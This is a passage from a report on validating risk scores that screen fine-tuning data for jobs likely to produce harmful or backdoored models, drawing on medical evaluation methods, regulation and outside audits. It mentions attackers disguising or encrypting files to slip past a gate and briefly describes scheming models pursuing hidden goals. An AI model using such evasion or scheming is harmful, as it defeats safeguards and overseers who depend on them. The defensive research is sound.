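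For the milder actions, *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* (2007) offers a suitable version of net benefit, which subtracts the burden of every treatment given from the number of bad events prevented. Adding safety examples to the 538 flagged jobs would prevent the equivalent of 21.6 harmful models. The burden would be 538 × 0.05/9, or about 3.0, so the net benefit would be 18.6.

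How much harm each action prevents varies greatly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, removing the riskiest fifth of Alpaca or Dolly prevented between 29% and 86% of the rise in attack success rate, calculated from their figures. Filtering may also remove examples a customer needs, such as violent text for training a classifier to detect it. Adding refusals greatly reduced the damage in Qi and colleagues' experiment, but it might do little against a hidden trigger. Customers who add refusals themselves may also have their files rejected. According to a reply in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, OpenAI's initial scan can reject a file because it contains harmful requests, even if the answers refuse them. A company that offers fine-tuning could avoid this by adding its own refusals after the scan.

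Human review can make a gate acceptable to people who disagree about how to weigh wrongful refusals against missed harmful jobs. Suppose reviewers examine the 155 jobs that the agent flags when it has all its tools, and they judge 90% of the harmful jobs and 90% of the harmless ones correctly. They then refuse about 51 harmful jobs and 10 harmless ones. If each review counts as a tenth of a wrongful refusal, the net benefit is 47.8 at a threshold of 10% and 25.2 at 50%, where automatic refusal scored −42.8. Real reviewers may do worse, particularly on data that an attacker has written to look innocent. Review also means that strangers read the customer's files, which may be unacceptable for medical or legal records. A provider could instead review the customer's purpose, as OpenAI apparently does for its "trust tier".

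Extra tests are cheap enough for a company to run on most jobs. Microsoft and OpenAI already test finished models routinely, so their data scores are more useful for deciding which models to audit for longer.

### Disputed costs and extreme harms

Critics of net benefit object that nobody knows the gains and losses it depends on. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* (2019), a study of breast radiotherapy, notes that in most applications the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm are impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues accept that the weighting is subjective, but reply that a reasonable range of thresholds is enough. In their example, a doctor reasoning about prostate biopsy arrives at a range of 5% to 20%.

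This reply seems right for ordinary harms. A company that refuses any jobs is already trading wrongful refusals against dangerous models, so it can't avoid the judgement by leaving it out. Stating the range at least lets customers and the public dispute it. If the gate is best at some reasonable thresholds and worse than no gate at others, the company should admit that the gate's value is unproven or look for a milder action.

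*Decision curve analysis revisited* (2011) raises a more technical objection, that the size of an improvement depends on which outcome one counts. Its example compares tests that are right 90% and 99% of the time when half the cases are positive. At a threshold of 10%, the better test's advantage is 0.05 measured in true positives and 0.45 measured in true negatives. But a true positive is worth nine true negatives at that threshold, so the two figures describe the same gain in different units. The difference matters only if a company forgets the unit when it compares the gain with the cost of a better gate.

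Extreme harms are a more serious problem, because net benefit counts every harmful job as equally bad. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues describe two groups of patients with almost the same threshold, 10% and 11%, but the decision hardly matters for one group and is a matter of life and death for the other. Averaging a model's net benefit over the two groups would give them equal weight and could make the model look good even if it failed the patients who needed it most.

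The same can happen with fine-tuning. Suppose a company receives 100 harmful jobs. Of these, 99 each do as much damage as 9 wrongful refusals, and one, which helps somebody make a biological weapon, does the damage of 10,000. If the gate catches 56 of the 99 but misses the one, it prevents less than 5% of the total damage, yet its net benefit at a threshold of 10% is still about 45. The gate could plausibly miss that job, since somebody planning an attack has more reason to disguise the data than a customer who damages a model by accident.

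The remedy is to calculate net benefit separately for each kind of failure and weight the results by how much harm a correct refusal prevents:

total net benefit = NB₁ + (M₂ / M₁) × NB₂

For the rare catastrophe in this example, the threshold is about 0.01%. Hardly any score could show that a job's risk is below that, so a company that followed the rule literally might refuse nearly every job. Before doing so, it should consider how much harm a refusal would prevent, since an attacker may have other ways to get a similar model. It should also consider reviewing every job that touches on the dangerous subject, which could prevent much of the harm while burdening legitimate researchers far less.

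## How far should medicine's standards of evidence apply?

Medical researchers expect a prediction model to go through several kinds of study before it influences treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which concerns models for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, lists six stages. Researchers first build the model and test it internally, then test it in other places and at later times. Next, they run it on current patients without showing doctors its output. They then study its first use by doctors, compare it with ordinary care in a randomised trial, and monitor it after release. Most published data risk scores have reached only the first stage, and a few are partway through the second.

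### Reporting and bias

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) presents a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. It has 27 items with 52 parts. For example, researchers should define the outcome, justify the sample size, explain how they chose any threshold and give confidence intervals for performance. They should also say where readers can find the study protocol, or say that they didn't write one. The checklist covers how openly a study is reported rather than its quality, so a badly designed study can satisfy every item.

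Reviewers can judge quality with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the PROBAST checklist. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. These include whether the test cases represent the people the model is meant for, and whether information leaked from the building stage into the test, which makes a model look better than it is.

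Both checklists apply to fine-tuning with few changes if each fine-tuning job is treated as a patient. The table applies some of their main points to the studies of data risk scores described above. *Alignment Forecasting*, which predicted failures from four signals, is the most complete of these studies.

| Medical check | Counterpart for a data risk score | What published studies did |
|---|---|---|
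| Clear outcome | State the model, the settings, the test and the rise that counts as a failure | *Alignment Forecasting* did this; ranking studies mostly compare attack success rates |
| Enough cases | Collect enough failures from unrelated jobs | *Alignment Forecasting* had 95 failures, from only 27 pairs of model and dataset |
| Representative cases | Use real customers' jobs | Teams used public datasets or wrote their own |
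| Blind assessment | Hide the score from whoever grades the model | *Alignment Forecasting* used multiple-choice answers, which need no judge |
| No leakage | Fix every choice before the test | *Alignment Forecasting* used new models and datasets; some other teams made choices using test results |
| Appropriate measures | Report discrimination, calibration and net benefit | *Alignment Forecasting* reported the first two; ranking scores have no probabilities to calibrate |

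Leakage would be the easiest of these faults to fix, because the fix requires no extra training runs. The SQSD and MDF teams both made some of their choices while they could see the test results. Chen and colleagues, the statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, recommend writing the analysis plan in advance, locking the algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks the test data, and keeping the developers from seeing that data.

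They also warn about cases that a model does not assess. Suppose that, of 100 harmful jobs, a score flags 60, passes 20 and cannot process the other 20 because the files are encoded or too long. Its sensitivity is 75% among the jobs it processed, but 60% if the unprocessed jobs count as misses. If the gate lets unprocessed files through, the lower figure is safer to use, because an attacker could make a file unreadable on purpose.

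A company can check repeatability with even less effort by scoring the same file several times. This check matters when a language model reads the data to produce the score, because a file near the threshold might pass one time and fail the next.

### Running a score without acting on it

In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the doctors treating them do not see the predictions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but only 0.50 in the silent trial on 523 kidneys, where it flagged every kidney.

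The team first suspected that the new patients were different, since they were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis raised the AUROC to 0.85, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the team had used the same patients to find the fault. After the team retrained the model, a second silent trial gave an AUROC of 0.91.

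A fine-tuning service could have the same kind of problem if, for example, it changed how it marks the start of each message in a training file. To run a silent trial, the company would score every job but handle it as before, then compare the scores with its test results. None of the studies above ran one on a live service.

A silent trial can't show how attackers will respond to being blocked, because it blocks nothing and so gives them no reason to change their files. A high detection rate in the trial may therefore fall once developers start using the score to refuse jobs.

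### Testing the effect of a gate

An accurate medical model can still fail to help patients if doctors ignore it or have no useful treatment to offer. Researchers therefore run impact trials, which compare patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors don't. Collins and colleagues list separate guidelines for this work: DECIDE-AI for early use in clinics, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for trial reports.

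A fine-tuning company could randomly assign half its customers to the new gate and half to its existing checks. It would then compare how many harmful models each group received, how many of each group's harmless jobs it refused, and how much time each group lost. Assigning customers is better than assigning jobs, because otherwise a customer whose job was refused could resubmit the file and land in the other group.

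Suppose 1% of jobs normally give a customer a harmful model, and the gate cuts this to 0.44%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 3,600 independent jobs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large service could probably run a trial of that size.

An impact trial is less necessary for an automatic gate than for a medical model. If the gate refuses every job above a threshold, a silent trial shows which harmful models it would have stopped. An impact trial would also show how people react, such as whether honest customers leave and whether refused attackers return with better disguises. The trial would be more valuable if the score only advised human reviewers, who might ignore it or trust it too much.

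### Medicine's own record

Many medical models in daily use have never met these standards. Early warning scores combine measurements such as heart rate and breathing rate to identify hospital patients who are getting worse. British hospitals have to use them, and staff worldwide calculate them hundreds of millions of times a year.

*Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 95 studies, 84 of which tested a score on outside data. Of those 84 studies, 69 (82%) assessed discrimination, 15 (18%) assessed calibration (13 according to the abstract) and only 4 (5%) showed a calibration plot. Most of the 15 relied on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. No study reported a Brier score or net benefit, and a quarter of the outside tests included fewer than 35 patients who had the outcome. Gerry and colleagues rated all 95 studies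 at high risk of bias.

By these measures, *Alignment Forecasting* is better reported than nearly all the research behind early warning scores, which hospitals use every day. But Gerry and colleagues note that other reviews have found little evidence that these scores help patients, and they suggest poor methods as a possible reason.

The review covers studies from 2001 to 2019, and the first TRIPOD checklist appeared only in 2015, so the review doesn't show that checklists fail. Incomplete reporting is still a problem, though. In *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, reviewers decided against a full PROBAST+AI assessment because many studies, most of them older than the tool, lacked details about leakage, calibration and thresholds. The assessment would mostly have measured missing information. Silent trials are also less standardized than the Toronto hospital's example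 might suggest. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, their methods vary widely and medicine has no formal guidance for them.

### Objections to borrowing the standards

One objection to applying medicine's standards to data risk scores is the cost of collecting outcomes. A hospital learns what happened to its patients in the course of treating them, but each outcome for a risk score requires a training run. This is a serious obstacle for a university team. The objection is weak when it comes from a company that sells fine-tuning, because the company trains the accepted jobs anyway.

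A harder problem is that companies replace models quickly. The first silent trial in Toronto ran from August to December 2020, and a base model could be out of date after a trial that long. If 1% of jobs fail, a service with 1,000 jobs a week would need about ten weeks to collect 100 failures. A service with 100 jobs a week would need nearly two years, by which time it might no longer offer the model.

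Smaller tests are still useful. After 25 failures, or about 2,500 jobs at the same rate, a company could usually tell whether its predictions were off by a factor of two overall. It could also validate its method for building scores by leaving out one base model at a time, as *Alignment Forecasting* did. A new model would then need a shorter silent trial instead of a complete new study. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". This fits fine-tuning well because a good result applies to particular models and customers at a particular time.

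Publishing a validation could also help attackers, who would learn which kinds of data get through. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should describe the full model, but they can state restrictions on access to it, for example because it is proprietary. A company could publish its definition of failure, the number of jobs it tested and its error rates with confidence intervals, while withholding the formula, the exact threshold and the attacks that succeeded. Outsiders could not then check the results themselves, so someone they trust would have to do it.

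The last objection is that a weak gate may be better than none, so a company that waits for good evidence will let harmful jobs through in the meantime. This can be true, as the net benefit calculations showed for a gate that misses 44% of harmful jobs. But those calculations needed an estimate of the false positive rate, which a company doesn't have for an untested gate. They also assumed that the company's other checks stayed the same.

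An invented example shows what can happen if they don't. A company audits every trained model and catches 60 of 100 harmful ones. It then adds a gate that it expects to stop 90 of them, and to save money it audits only one in five of the jobs that pass. If the gate works as expected, the company now stops about 91. If the gate really stops only 30, the audits catch about 8 of the remaining 70, and the total falls from 60 to 38 while the company believes it has risen to 91. The gate would have to stop about 55 of the 100 to make up for the dropped audits.

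Paying customers also have a strong claim to better evidence. A customer whose data is refused can't show that the score was wrong, because nobody trained the model on that data. A patient who doubts a risk estimate can ask another doctor, but a customer who needs a particular closed model may have no other provider.

### What current rules require

Among current rules, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to requiring evidence about training data. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Appendix 3.4 requires companies that sign the code to give evaluation teams training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for each systemic risk and evaluation method. This duty concerns access for people who evaluate the company's own models and does not set an error rate for a screen that refuses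 customers' files.

The American state laws focus on publication and reporting. California's SB 53 requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

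None of these accounts describes a duty to show that a fine-tuning screen works. A company might describe its screen in a published framework, and an auditor could then check that the screen exists and runs as described, but that check would not show how often the screen is wrong. Medicine's checklists are not laws either, and Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as largely unregulated.

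### Outside assessment

Developers do not always measure how well the checks on their own training work. Anthropic screened the simulated tasks used to train Claude Mythos Preview but had "not quantified the effectiveness" of this screening, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), as quoted by MINT Research. The screening did not catch every problematic task before training. The simulated tasks were Anthropic's own rather than customers' data, but the same kind of evidence is missing.

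Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine how developers train their models. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It describes three kinds of assessment:

- In checkpoint evaluations, assessors test partly trained versions of a model.
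- In data inspections, they examine the training data and the tasks and rewards used in training.
- In process reviews, they examine the developer's record of what went wrong during training and how it responded.

Apollo argues that a developer's claims about its training lack credibility because they rest on private information. Apollo has an interest in outside assessments because it intends to carry them out, but its argument applies equally well to a gate. A company's claim that its gate wrongly refuses only 1% of harmless jobs rests on customers' files that outsiders can't see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) is more cautious, stating that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them.

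Limited access is the main obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to training data and internal results as "currently highly limited". *Expanding External Access* suggests that companies could share filter thresholds with evaluators, but only in an experimental arrangement that goes beyond current practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing evaluators inside companies, where they could check the integrity of training data and watch the staff who run training.

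### How a confidential validation could work

In one of Apollo's suggestions, assessors send the developer grading instructions, and the developer runs these on its data and returns the scores, so the assessors never see the data. For a fine-tuning gate, an assessor could similarly send a program that compares past scores with test results, and the company would return only the counts, without sharing customers' files. The assessor would still need some assurance that the company had included every job. As one safeguard, the company could send the assessor a sealed record of each score before training begins, so that it could not later drop or change unfavorable ones.

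A recent experiment suggests a way to test the gate on files that the company has never seen. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation of a Gemini model. MINT Research says the evaluation ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the operator cannot read. Google and AVERI, an independent auditing institute, both approved the code, then put in the encrypted model and the encrypted test questions. AVERI could not see the model's weights, Google could not see the questions, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

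To validate a gate, the company would put in its scoring program, and the assessor would put in a secret collection of harmless and harmful training files. Only the scores would come out, so the company could not adjust the gate to suit the files, and the assessor could not leak the gate's workings to attackers.

The pilot was less secure than this ideal because some of Google's code could not be inspected and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine. The encryption slowed the computation by less than 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The whole model fitted on one graphics processor, which would make it much easier to run than a large fine-tuning job.

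Finding out which files are really dangerous would therefore be harder than scoring them. The company could first hand over its sealed scores and then train its model on the assessor's files outside the enclave. The company would then see the files, so the assessor would need new ones for the next test. The assessor would also learn little from this method about how often the gate refuses real customers, and would still need the counts from the company's own records.

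An assessor whose income depends on the company may be reluctant to report bad results. AVERI accepts no cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts credits for using their models. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that for audits on a larger scale, companies could pay into a common fund or pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.
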